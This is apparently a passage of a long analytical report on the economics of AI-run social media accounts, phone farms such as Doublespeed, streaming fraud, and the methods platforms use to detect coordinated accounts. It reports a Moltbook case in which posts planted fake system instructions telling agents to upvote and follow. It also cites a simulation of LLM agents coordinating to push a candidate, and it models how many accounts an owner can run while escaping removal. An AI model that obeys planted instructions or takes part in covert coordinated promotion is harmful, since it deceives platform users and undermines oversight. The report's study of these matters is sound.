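A person can earn a living wage on X from text and pictures, at least in good months. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocative stories about dating as Murray Hill Guy, has made just under $80,000 from the platform since June 2024. He typically makes $3,000 to $10,000 a month, but the total averages slightly under $3,000 a month, so the early months must have paid much less. At two to three hours of work a day,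 that average is about $39 an hour.

Lefkowitz's income casts doubt on FluxNote's estimate for X. At $8 to $12 per million, earning $3,000 a month would take 250 to 375 million views by verified users, and his breakthrough post got a little over 50 million views, counting unverified users. A sponsor, the betting site Polymarket, also paid him $1,500 for one post, enough to run the cheaper video account above for eight months. An agent would have to find such a sponsor, and the agents that ran radio stations for Andon Labs sold only one real sponsorship between them.

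Passionfruit's creator, with 55,000 followers, made $26.27 from three eligible TikTok videos, or $8.76 each. That would cover a video that costs $4.80 to make, but not one that costs $24. About 90% of the creator's usual output didn't qualify for payment, so even an established account run by a person may have to change its format to earn anything from the programme.

*Creator Says AI-Generated Facebook Posts Bring In $10K A Month* (Michelle, 2026) reports an undocumented claim by a man in Mississippi that he earns $10,000 a month from fictional posts, which he writes with help from AI and designs to provoke outrage. At 50 cents per 1,000 counted views, he would need 20 million a month. Four accounts in the TikTok study had more than 25 million views in a month, so the claim is possible, but accounts that large are exceptional. Facebook's actual rate may also be quite different.

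Reviews collected by sellers of AI tools are even weaker evidence. Yapper.so, a website that offers ready-made prompts for viral videos, displays reviews from customers who say their income has risen. One of those customers also promotes the site in the profile of an Instagram account with 398,000 followers. Davis also sells a course, but the payout records make his income easier to believe.

Success also attracts imitators. Davis regrets publishing a video that showed how he made his sleep documentaries with AI, because scores of similar videos appeared within days. He expects individuals to have until about 2027 to make good money from long AI-generated videos before large media companies crowd them out. He may be wrong about the date, but cheaper production helps every competitor. If the cost of making a video halves and four times as many channels compete for the same viewers, it will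 be harder for the average channel to break even.

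## Who gains from such accounts and who pays

The companies that sell tools, courses and promotional services have the safest income from AI-run accounts, because customers pay them before anyone knows whether an account will succeed. The accounts' owners bear most of the risk. An owner can spread it by running many accounts, provided the platform doesn't notice that they have the same owner.

### Fifty accounts instead of one

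Suppose a new account has a 2% chance of a hit. An owner with one account will almost certainly fail. With 50 independent accounts, the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Opening more accounts doesn't make the average one more profitable. If each loses $100 on average, 50 of them will lose about $5,000. Running many accounts makes sense for an owner whose accounts make money on average but who couldn't afford a long run of failures. It may also help an owner who copies whatever succeeds on one account to the others.

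Real accounts are rarely independent. Fifty accounts that share a model, a format and a set of instructions will tend to fail together. If they always all succeed or all fail, the chance of a hit is 2%, the same as for a single account.

Removal is a bigger problem. Suppose each account also has a 2% chance of getting caught before it earns anything. If the platform removes only the accounts it catches, the owner still has a 63% chance of a hit that survives. But if catching one account leads the platform to all the others, the owner needs at least one hit and also needs every account to escape. For n accounts:

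chance of success = (1 − 0.98ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ

| Accounts | Chance of at least one hit | Chance that none gets caught | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 15% |
| 34 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 64% | 36% | 23% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% | 12% |

With these invented figures, an owner does best with about 34 accounts, and does worse with 100 than with ten. The formula overstates how well the owner does, because it ignores the extra complaints that a popular account is likely to attract.

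An operator can lose thousands of linked accounts at once. Joe Lim's company, Floodify, ran 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak and posted about 50,000 videos a day for record labels and other clients, he says in New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026). It once accidentally posted the same video to 7,000 accounts and lost them all. They amounted to about a tenth of its peak number, so the mistake alone would not necessarily have ruined the company. Lim later closed Floodify after it grew too fast and fell behind on orders.

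An owner can limit such losses by dividing the accounts into groups that share nothing, but each group then needs its own devices and material. Payment programmes make this harder, because collecting all the income under one name lets the platform connect the accounts easily.

Many owners of large networks earn money from clients instead. In clipping, an agency pays people to post short extracts of a song, film or podcast from ordinary-looking accounts. New York Magazine found that agencies usually offer $1 or $2 per 1,000 views, compared with the 40 cents to $1 that TikTok's own programme is thought to pay. One agency's founder says his top clipper has earned over $100,000 from thousands of accounts. But agencies pay the advertised rate only until the client's budget runs out. Another agency reports that a campaign costing less than $10,000 got nearly 100 million views, or about 10 cents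 per 1,000, so the clippers earned nothing for most of those views.

### Doublespeed

Doublespeed, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, sells the many-accounts method as a subscription. It raised $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, it offered clients control of thousands of accounts and used physical phones to make their activity look human. The company promised "Never pay a human again" on its website, according to a New York Magazine profile quoted in *Will AI Grifters Push Everyone Back to the Analog World?* (Harris, 2026). Its characters included a 62-year-old mother in Phoenix and a young skater in Atlanta.

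Plans cost $1,500 to $7,500 a month, according to Ynet's *Public opinion for sale*, and the most expensive allowed up to 3,000 posts, which works out at $2.50 each. The software made dozens of variations on a video and copied the ones that did well. Zuhair Lakhani, one of the two founders, said that a client had got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. At 50 cents per 1,000 views, those would have earned at most $2,350, so clients on the most expensive plan need the posts to sell something.

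In late 2025 an anonymous hacker got into the company's systems. He told 404 Media that he had reported the weakness on 31 October and still had access when its article appeared that December. He could control about 1,100 phones, and proved it by taking a picture with one of them, which seemed to be in a rack with others. He could also see which TikTok accounts each phone used and what tasks were waiting.

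The hacker supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. The others may have promoted something earlier, or Doublespeed may have been "warming up" the accounts, its term for making them look authentic before the advertising starts. Ynet attributes "tens of thousands" of accounts to the company, far more than the hacker listed, but the list may not have been complete.

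One account, named Chloe Davis, had posted nearly 200 slideshows of an AI-generated middle-aged woman discussing her aches and pains. Each ended with a picture of someone using a particular brand of massage roller. Another account showed a supposed UCLA student who called the supplements industry a scam while promoting a moringa supplement. The text on the bottle in her hand was gibberish. Other accounts advertised dating apps, language lessons and a Bible app.

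In 2026 a hacker got into a backend system and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. Penligent, a security company, dates that report to April. An owner who puts every account under one control system takes on a risk unrelated to the platform, because a single intruder may be able to take over all of them.

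The business was less automated than its publicity implied. The headline of IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* overstates the automation, since the company said that people did about 5% of the work, adding finishing touches. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, which relays the New York Magazine profile, reports that the accounts still needed human input in mid-2026.

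Five per cent can also be a lot of work. Spending one minute on each of a client's 3,000 monthly posts would take 50 hours a month. *Doublespeed*, a page about the company by its investor a16z, lists four employees. Working full time on nothing else, they could check the posts of about 13 such clients. Doublespeed claims a waiting list of about 6,000 companies, so it has a strong reason to remove the remaining human work. The size of the list doesn't show how many of those companies would pay, however.

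People were in charge throughout. Doublespeed ran the accounts and phones and collected subscription fees, while its clients supplied the products and hoped for sales. It isn't known who chose the posts, or whether the finishing touches included rejecting bad ones. The accounts therefore fall somewhere between assisted accounts and agent-run accounts with an operator. On its page, a16z calls them "autonomous creators" but also describes one person orchestrating what used to take a team of 30.

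### Selling tools and courses

The people who teach others to make money from AI accounts don't need those accounts to succeed. If 1,000 people each pay $50 for a course and open one account, the seller takes in $50,000. If 2% of those accounts have a hit, 20 customers can give honest testimonials, and the other 980 will probably say nothing.

Some success stories are invented. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* describes a flood of AI-generated stories about people who got rich with AI. It opens with Mira, a character said to get 30 million views a week, whose latest post supposedly earned $6,500 from an energy drink company. The fee is believable, but 30 million views a week is about 130 million a month, well above the average of about 87 million for the two most viewed accounts in AI Forensics' sample of 354.

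A story like Mira's can make money even if Mira doesn't exist, because the story itself gets views and can send readers to a course. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, quoted by Willison (2026), describes "influencer hustlebros" who teach each other to make AI influencers. Some of them presumably run profitable accounts, though teaching a method attracts imitators, as Adavia Davis found with his sleep documentaries.

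Companies that sell video generation also get paid before the account owner does. *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment by Olivia Moore, a partner at a16z, who ran an account for Janie, an invented student going through sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama. Moore made every decision herself. She spent 30 minutes a day on the account and $100 on credits, or about $5 for each of the 20 videos. She reports that Janie's first video got almost 100,000 views and that the account had 1,300 followers within a week, still far short of the 10,000 that TikTok's payment programme requires. Moore wasn't trying to make a profit, but an owner who was would have paid the same amount.

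### What the platforms want

Platforms gain from cheaply made posts if people watch them, since more viewing makes room for more advertisements. They also have their own AI products to promote. In *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, Hutchinson (2026) points out that social media companies encourage people to use AI even while they restrict the results. He thinks they overestimated how much users wanted it, and he expects some platform to ban AI-generated content completely. A small platform might attract users that way, but a ban would be awkward for a company like Meta, which is building its own image and video models.

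*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models what a platform would do if it earned less on human creators' content than on AI-generated content. In the model, the platform sells as much AI content as it can without driving away one of its two creators. The result may not carry over to free feeds, because the model assumes that consumers pay for content. But it suggests why a platform might tolerate human creators' complaints until they threaten to leave. A platform would also have more reason to favour AI content that it generates itself than posts from an agent-run account whose owner expects a share of the income.

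Undisclosed advertising threatens the platforms more directly, because it competes with the advertising they sell. New York Magazine reports that a clipping campaign costs about $1 per 1,000 views, while an official TikTok advertisement can cost ten times as much. If a company hires a network of fake fans instead of buying advertisements, TikTok carries the videos but gets none of the fee. But clips are hard to tell from ordinary posts, and removing every undisclosed advertisement would remove some of the engagement that makes advertising space valuable.

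TikTok has responded mildly to the cases journalists brought to it. It removed a batch of clips New York Magazine sent, and it added AI labels to the Doublespeed accounts 404 Media flagged. Viewers can learn from an AI label that the woman with the massage roller isn't real, but not that somebody paid for the post. Moore's account got its first warning for failing to disclose a partnership with a shop she had made up. TikTok had labelled only eight of her 20 videos as AI-generated. One account can't establish TikTok's priorities, but one would expect such a warning from a company that sells advertising.

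Investors can have interests on both sides too. Marc Andreessen, who sent Truth Terminal its $50,000, co-founded a16z and sits on Meta's board. Doublespeed has said it plans to expand to Instagram, and 404 Media judges that its service would clearly break Meta's rules on authentic identity there.

### How a shared pool dilutes earnings

The cost to human creators depends partly on how a platform pays. Some services put a fixed amount of money into a pool each month and divide it by plays or views. Others pay a set rate per view. Suppose human musicians get 1 million plays a month, and the service either divides a pool of $10,000 or pays one cent per play:

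| What happens | Human plays | AI plays that count | Human income from the pool | Human income at one cent per play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI music | 1,000,000 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| AI plays come on top | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| AI plays replace human ones | 750,000 | 250,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| AI plays come on top, but the service discards 85% as fake | 1,000,000 | 37,500 | $9,639 | $10,000 |

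With a pool, human musicians lose $2,000 in the second row even though nobody has stopped listening to them. They would lose nothing there with a set rate, because the service would pay out an extra $2,500. But a set rate doesn't protect musicians if listeners switch to AI music, and the service can always lower the rate.

A shared royalty pool also rewards fraud. Someone who uploads tracks and has bots play them collects money that would otherwise go to musicians with real listeners, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Cheap AI music makes this easier because the fraudster can spread the fake plays over thousands of tracks, so that none looks suspiciously popular.

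### Uploads, listeners and bots

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published unusually detailed figures on AI content. Like social networks, it receives large numbers of uploads that cost little to make. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and almost 75,000 in April 2026, or 44% of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the number at nearly 90,000 by October, more than half of uploads on peak days.

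These tracks have a much smaller audience. Most are never played, and together they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, plays of AI music by real people make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The share is low partly because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. But *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that of more than 53,000 new subscribers who joined from competitors in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. One track is a small part of a library of hundreds, but people do listen to AI music when a service recommends it or lets others spread it.

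On Deezer, too, most fraudulent streams are of music not made by AI. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud at 8% of all streams in 2025. Even if AI tracks had reached 3% of streams that year, and 85% of those streams were fake, they would have accounted for less than a third of the fraud. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its royalty pool, so it calls the effect on human musicians' royalties minimal. It sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a commercial interest in presenting the threat as large and its response as effective.

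An agent's owner can confuse the same three quantities. Publishing 100 videos a day is easy whether or not anyone wants to watch them, and a rising view count may come from bots. If the agent treats fake views as a sign of success, it will make more of whatever the bots played.

### What happens to human creators' income

Forecasts of lost income are easier to find than measurements. A study by CISAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in the study and repeats the figure in its announcements. However, Deezer's own experience suggests that a service can prevent much of the damage from diluted payments. In the Deezer survey, 69% of people thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, though most of them would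 have no way of knowing whether it does.

On social media, the people most at risk seem to be those who do interchangeable promotional work. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* describes apps that recruit up to dozens of people to open new TikTok accounts and post hundreds or thousands of videos. These people do by hand what Doublespeed sells. One Doublespeed account promoted Playkit, an agency that pays people to advertise products on TikTok and could lose business to such accounts.

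On TikTok Shop, creators earn commission on the products in their videos. 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider article, explains that brands can now generate hundreds of sales videos a month without paying creators or sending them samples. People who make such videos as a side job are most at risk of being replaced, because they tend to repeat the same lines about discounts and deadlines. Creators with loyal followers are safer. One marketing executive's team tests ideas with AI characters and gives the successful ideas to human creators, who he says usually get better results. Some companies refuse AI altogether, including the household appliance maker SharkNinja, which reportedly bans it in its affiliate programme.

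None of this shows how much income human creators have lost. A TikTok seller whose commissions fall may have lost viewers to AI videos, other people, or a change in the feed, and only TikTok has the data to separate these causes.

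## How platforms detect automated and coordinated accounts

Platforms are better at finding groups of linked accounts than at recognising a single agent. Fifty accounts with one owner tend to share phones, payees, pictures or habits, but an agent that posts one video a day from its owner's account may look the same as a person using a scheduler. Even a correct detection doesn't show that an account has broken a rule, because a platform may allow automation and AI-made posts while forbidding deception.

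### Four properties of an account

An account is automated if software does the posting, and AI-made if a model produces the content. It is inauthentic if it misleads people about who is behind it, and coordinated if it follows a plan shared with other accounts. Each property can occur without the others. A newspaper account that posts every new headline by script is automated but not AI-made, because journalists write the headlines. A hobbyist's account is AI-made but not automated if the hobbyist generates the videos with a model and uploads them by hand. Fans who agree to post the same hashtag at noon are coordinated but authentic.

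| Account | Automated | AI-made | Inauthentic | Coordinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, labelled as AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One agent, unlabelled | Yes | Yes | If it poses as a person | No |
| Fifty agents with one owner | Yes | Yes | If they hide their common owner | Yes |
| Agents with different owners that converge without instructions to do so | Yes | Yes | Depends on each account | No, though they may appear to be |

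Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" form of this, in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so a network of false identities used to sell supplements can now meet the definition.

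Neither solo agent meets the definition, because one account isn't a network. An agent that poses as a person could still break a rule against fake accounts, though. The fifty agents meet the definition if their owner invents fifty people and works to make them look real. A publisher that runs fifty recipe channels under its own name doesn't meet it, and neither do the converging agents, because nobody controls them all.

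Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these cases applies. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts on which AI-generated men and women praised Donald Trump's movement, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that groups of these accounts used identical wording, profile pictures and sound effects, and that the same characters appeared on several accounts. TikTok called the accounts spam from people chasing engagement and said there was no sign of a covert influence operation.

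The people in the videos don't exist, so the accounts are AI-made, and they are inauthentic if they present these people as real. The identical wording suggests coordination, but imitators copying a successful format would produce some of the same overlap. It isn't publicly known who chose the posts, who holds the accounts or whether anyone earns money from them. Zuhair Lakhani of Doublespeed told the newspaper that one person could easily handle the work, at $1 to $3 per post.

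### Classifying one account at a time

An account classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate whether an account is a bot. Early systems used fixed rules, such as flagging accounts that posted very often or repeated the same phrases. Language models have made those signals less reliable, because an agent can write new text for every post and reply to each comment in context.

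*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects accounts that use language models. It uses profile information, including the account's age, follower count and biography. It also records the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and compresses the string. Repetitive histories compress more, so 200 original posts in a row shrink to about a dozen characters. Two detectors estimate how likely it is that AI wrote each post, and the classifier uses the average, spread and extremes of those scores.

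The TRACE-Bot classifier correctly sorted 98.46% of accounts in one data set and 97.50% in another, but it would probably do worse on a platform today. The first data set combines bots from 2023 with human accounts from older collections, several dating from 2017 to 2019, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell old accounts from new ones. Posts from those years also predate ChatGPT, which many real users now use to draft posts. The second data set comes from a simulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AI-text detectors make mistakes and treat the detectors' scores only as supporting evidence.

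The string of letters would also be of little use for accounts that earn money from video. An agent that publishes a lighthouse video every morning produces only Os, but so does a person who makes lighthouse videos and never reposts anything.

### Comparing accounts with one another

Each of fifty accounts can look normal on its own even if the group looks strange. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) identifies the assumption behind most searches for coordination, which is that genuine users behave with some individuality. Researchers look for accounts that have too much in common:

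1. They count how often each account used each item, such as a hashtag, a link or a repost of a particular post. An account's counts form a list of numbers, called a vector.
2. They multiply each count by a weight that is larger for rarer items.
3. They calculate how similar each pair of vectors is.
4. They link the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then look for clusters of linked accounts.

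Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, use these formulas for the second and third steps:

weight = ln(1 + all accounts ÷ accounts that used the item)

cosine similarity = (A₁ × B₁ + A₂ × B₂ + …) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A₁ and B₁ are the two accounts' weighted counts for the first item, and so on. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if two accounts use the same items in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no item in common.

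As an invented example, take three accounts on a platform with 1,000:

| | Popular hashtag (used by 500 accounts) | Rare link (used by 10 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1.10 | 4.62 |
| Account A | 3 uses | 2 uses |
| Account B | 1 use | 3 uses |
| Account C | 4 uses | 0 uses |

Without the weights, A is slightly more similar to C (0.83) than to B (0.79). With them, A's similarity to B rises to 0.97 and its similarity to C falls to 0.34, because the weights count a shared rare link more than a shared popular hashtag, which is much more likely to be a coincidence.

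The threshold is a matter of judgement. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 links among 49,333 accounts and ignored clusters with fewer than six members. This left 11 clusters containing 542 accounts in total, about 1.1% of those studied, which the researchers examined by hand. The manual check matters because a rule that keeps the top 1 in 100,000 links will return some links even if every account acts independently.

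A fixed similarity threshold can also wrongly flag busy accounts, since two people who post constantly will share many popular items by chance. Silva and colleagues correct for this by simulating how similar two accounts would be by chance at each level of activity. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of simulated pairs were that similar at the less active pair's level of activity, compared with over 90% at the more active pair's level.

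The evidence is too weak to support Silva and colleagues' conclusion that the less active pair was probably coordinated. About 1% of independent pairs would pass their test by chance, or roughly 8,000 of the 800,000 linked pairs in their sample. No more than that actually passed.

The method works better when it combines evidence from several kinds of item and from all of an account's partners. Across nine known operations, the best version had on average a 75% chance of ranking a random operation account above a random ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. That chance ranged from almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one. About half of the known operation accounts had too little activity for the method to score them.

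### How large a group has to be

Small groups are hard to find in large populations, and Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated how hard. For each pair of accounts they estimate p, the probability that two independent accounts would act so close together in time, and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs score 0 on average. The group's signal is the average score of all the pairs in it. For a signal of 2, a typical pair would have a p of about 5%. Their formulas give the following limits for three example groups:

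| Accounts in the group | Accounts in the population | Signal below which no test is reliable | Signal above which fast tests work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 20 |

Between the two limits, a search through every possible group might succeed but would take far too long. The average signal across 26 real operations was between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how much of the similarity the researchers attributed to coincidence. At the upper end of that range, a fast test could detect a group of fifty among 10,000 accounts, but not a group of ten among 10,000 or a group of fifty among a million. The limits are approximate because the formulas assume a single group whose members all resemble each other equally. A platform can improve its chances by searching a smaller population, such as accounts that post about the same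 subject.

Combining different kinds of action should also make coordination easier to detect. In theory, a group that coordinates equally in four independent ways can be detected when the signal in each is half as strong as detection from one alone would require. In practice the gain was smaller, because a typical pair of accounts shared only one or two of the seven kinds of action.

A tight cluster of accounts doesn't prove coordination. Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense groups in nearly every test, including tests where the group was not the operation. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, a median of 4% to 22% of the selected accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how they modeled coincidence. The rest were mostly ordinary accounts.

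### Agents that converge

Language models make it riskier to assume that accounts that behave similarly have the same owner. If a storm damages a lighthouse overnight, agents with different owners may all find the story at seven in the morning and use the same model to write similar captions. A similarity network could link these accounts even though nobody coordinated them. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour by its deliberate intent to deceive, which a similarity score can't establish. Language models can also hide common ownership, because one owner can have fifty agents that each write in a different style.

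*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how little instruction agents need to coordinate. The researchers simulated a social network of 50 agents and told ten of them to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the ten knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met every five rounds to vote on a strategy. Agents that were only told who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as those that held meetings.

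The simulation suggests that the owner of fifty agents wouldn't need to write a detailed plan for them to begin sharing each other's posts, so a platform might find no such plan even if it could read the owner's instructions. It doesn't show that unconnected agents would work together, because the researchers gave all ten agents the same goal.

A stranger can also trick agents into acting together. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) studied 228,684 posts on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, from 28 January to 13 February 2026. On 31 January, two accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman made 7,179 posts, about 3% of the collection. Of these, 1,884 contained fake hidden system instructions telling other agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. Any agents that obeyed would have looked coordinated, even though their owners had not agreed to work together. 10a Labs did not measure how many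 obeyed.

The other 5,295 posts repeated a slogan about trading "karma", Moltbook's form of reputation, and 4,999 of them appeared in a single minute. The similar names and shared text suggest that one person ran both accounts, though the study includes no direct proof. Whoever ran them probably used a simple script to post through Moltbook's programming interface. A platform can detect a burst like this without a similarity network, and a limit on posting speed would have stopped most of the posts.

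Alethea's *PromptPasta* lists the simple signs that exposed a network using AI to post about American politics: accounts opened in batches, reused profile pictures, identical replies and a lack of original posts. Investigators can check for these signs without deciding whether AI wrote the text.

### Phones, logins and payees

Platforms can also compare information that outsiders can't see, such as devices, phone numbers and payout details. This is most useful against owners of many accounts, such as Doublespeed with its 1,100 phones. Language models have affected these signals less than any others, since they make text cheaper but not phones or verified payees. The signals can show that accounts share an owner, but not whether an agent or a person chose the posts. An agency that manages fifty clients' accounts from one office may also look much like a network of fake accounts.

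In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested sign-up checks for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. They built a program that could open accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram without a person completing any step. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the program's accounts immediately. This shows that opening an account can be fully automated on some platforms, but the program followed fixed steps, so the test doesn't show that an AI agent could work out the process alone.

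Payment records help a platform less if the money never passes through it. Researchers paid ten sellers of fake likes and followers in cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of the payments to a seller's wallet. One of those wallets had received about $265,000 in 26 months. If an AI agent earned its income from crypto tips, the platform would have no payee to compare across accounts.

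### Labels and other marks in the content

A platform can learn that a post is AI-made from the account holder's own declaration, from a hidden mark that some generators add, or from its own detector. Stanusch and colleagues checked how often this happened on TikTok in 2025. They looked at 25,150 posts from accounts that published only AI-made content:

| How the post was marked | Posts | Share |
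| --- | --- | --- |
| No label or disclosure | 13,934 | 55.40% |
| Label from the account holder | 7,630 | 30.34% |
| Disclosure in the caption or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.71% |
| Label from TikTok | 347 | 1.38% |
| Hidden mark that apparently means "not AI" | 293 | 1.17% |

The 1.38% figure makes TikTok's detector look somewhat worse than it is, because TikTok has little reason to label a post that its owner has already declared. Among the 14,574 posts that their owners had not declared, TikTok still labelled only 2.4%.

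Stanusch and colleagues also estimate that TikTok's detection is 95% accurate, but their counts don't support this. If the hidden mark means what they think it does, TikTok's system classified 640 of the posts and was right about 347 of them, or 54%. Most of the other posts had no visible classification. TikTok may have detected more AI content than it chose to label, which an outsider couldn't see.

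Declarations depend on account holders being honest and remembering to make them. Only 10% of account holders labelled their posts consistently, and 29.6% never did. Labels made no clear difference to a video's views, so account holders seem to have little to fear from adding one.

These marks are more useful for pictures and video than for the rest of an agent's work. A comment of a dozen words gives a text detector very little to analyse. Even a perfect detector would show only that a post is AI-made.

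### What model providers can see

The company that supplies the model can see the instructions behind a post, which the platform normally can't. In March 2025 Anthropic detected an "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude to coordinate over 100 social media bots, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*. Anthropic published its findings that April. The operation was a business, so a person or company was selling the service, even if the model handled much of the daily work.

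OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of users who generated comments and images criticising American tariffs. Their prompts specified that the results should leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and show only President Trump. OpenAI could see this instruction, whereas a platform would have seen only an ordinary political cartoon. OpenAI linked the group to a network of accounts that were probably inauthentic.

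The instructions given to an AI model don't always reveal a coordinated operation. A bakery and a network of fake customers could send the same request for thirty cheerful captions. Platforms and AI providers could identify more of these operations by sharing information, but this would expose the private prompts of many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Why a good detector still flags the wrong accounts

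Suppose a platform has a million accounts and agents run 1% of them, or 10,000. Its detector catches 90% of the agent-run accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

agent-run accounts caught = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

other accounts wrongly flagged = 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

More than half of the flags are mistakes, even though the detector is right about 99% of ordinary accounts. There are so many ordinary accounts that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are agents to catch. The table varies the assumptions for the same million accounts:

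| Agent-run share | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 98.46% | 1.54% | 9,846 | 15,246 | 39% |

The last row uses TRACE-Bot's best accuracy and assumes the same error rate for bots and people. On those assumptions, about six in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

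Staff could review every flag in the first row. At five minutes each, 18,900 reviews would take 1,575 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. That is manageable for a million accounts but much less so for a billion. Reviewers also face the original difficulty of deciding from the outside whether a person chose the posts.

A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Requiring both to agree would then leave 8,100 correct flags and only 99 wrong ones. But the mistakes are likely to overlap. Someone who drafts captions with ChatGPT and schedules them for nine o'clock every day may innocently trigger both a text detector and a timing detector.

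Platforms can avoid many wrong flags by checking accounts when they apply for payment. Suppose 5,000 accounts apply and agents run 20% of them. A detector that catches 90% of agent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would catch 900 agents and wrongly flag 40 humans, so 96% of its flags would be right. YouTube already reviews whole channels at this stage, but a mistake here does more harm to a human creator, who could lose their income.

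### What platforms actually remove

The best recent test of enforcement concerns fake engagement. From September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them. For €252 they received about 100,000 of these from 30,011 accounts. They then checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts that supplied it remained after five.

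| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

In the study, platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. The result for VKontakte, a Russian network, raises that average considerably. Across X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the average was 40%. The study reports TikTok's remaining engagement as 83.13% in the text but 68.13% in a table.

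Platforms often deleted fake accounts without removing the likes, comments and other engagement those accounts had produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement.

The researchers reported a sample of the accounts still online, and no platform removed more than a quarter of those reported to it. X, which had removed many accounts without prompting, removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers sent to the company directly, but left it on the posts they hadn't mentioned.

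An agent's owner can't use these removal rates to estimate how likely the account is to survive, because most of the 30,011 accounts were spam bots that existed to like and follow. Cyabra, which sells detection services and contributed to the study, says newer fake accounts interact less with each other and more with real people, and write comments that fit the conversation. If so, a test based on bulk engagement will overstate how well platforms detect these newer accounts.

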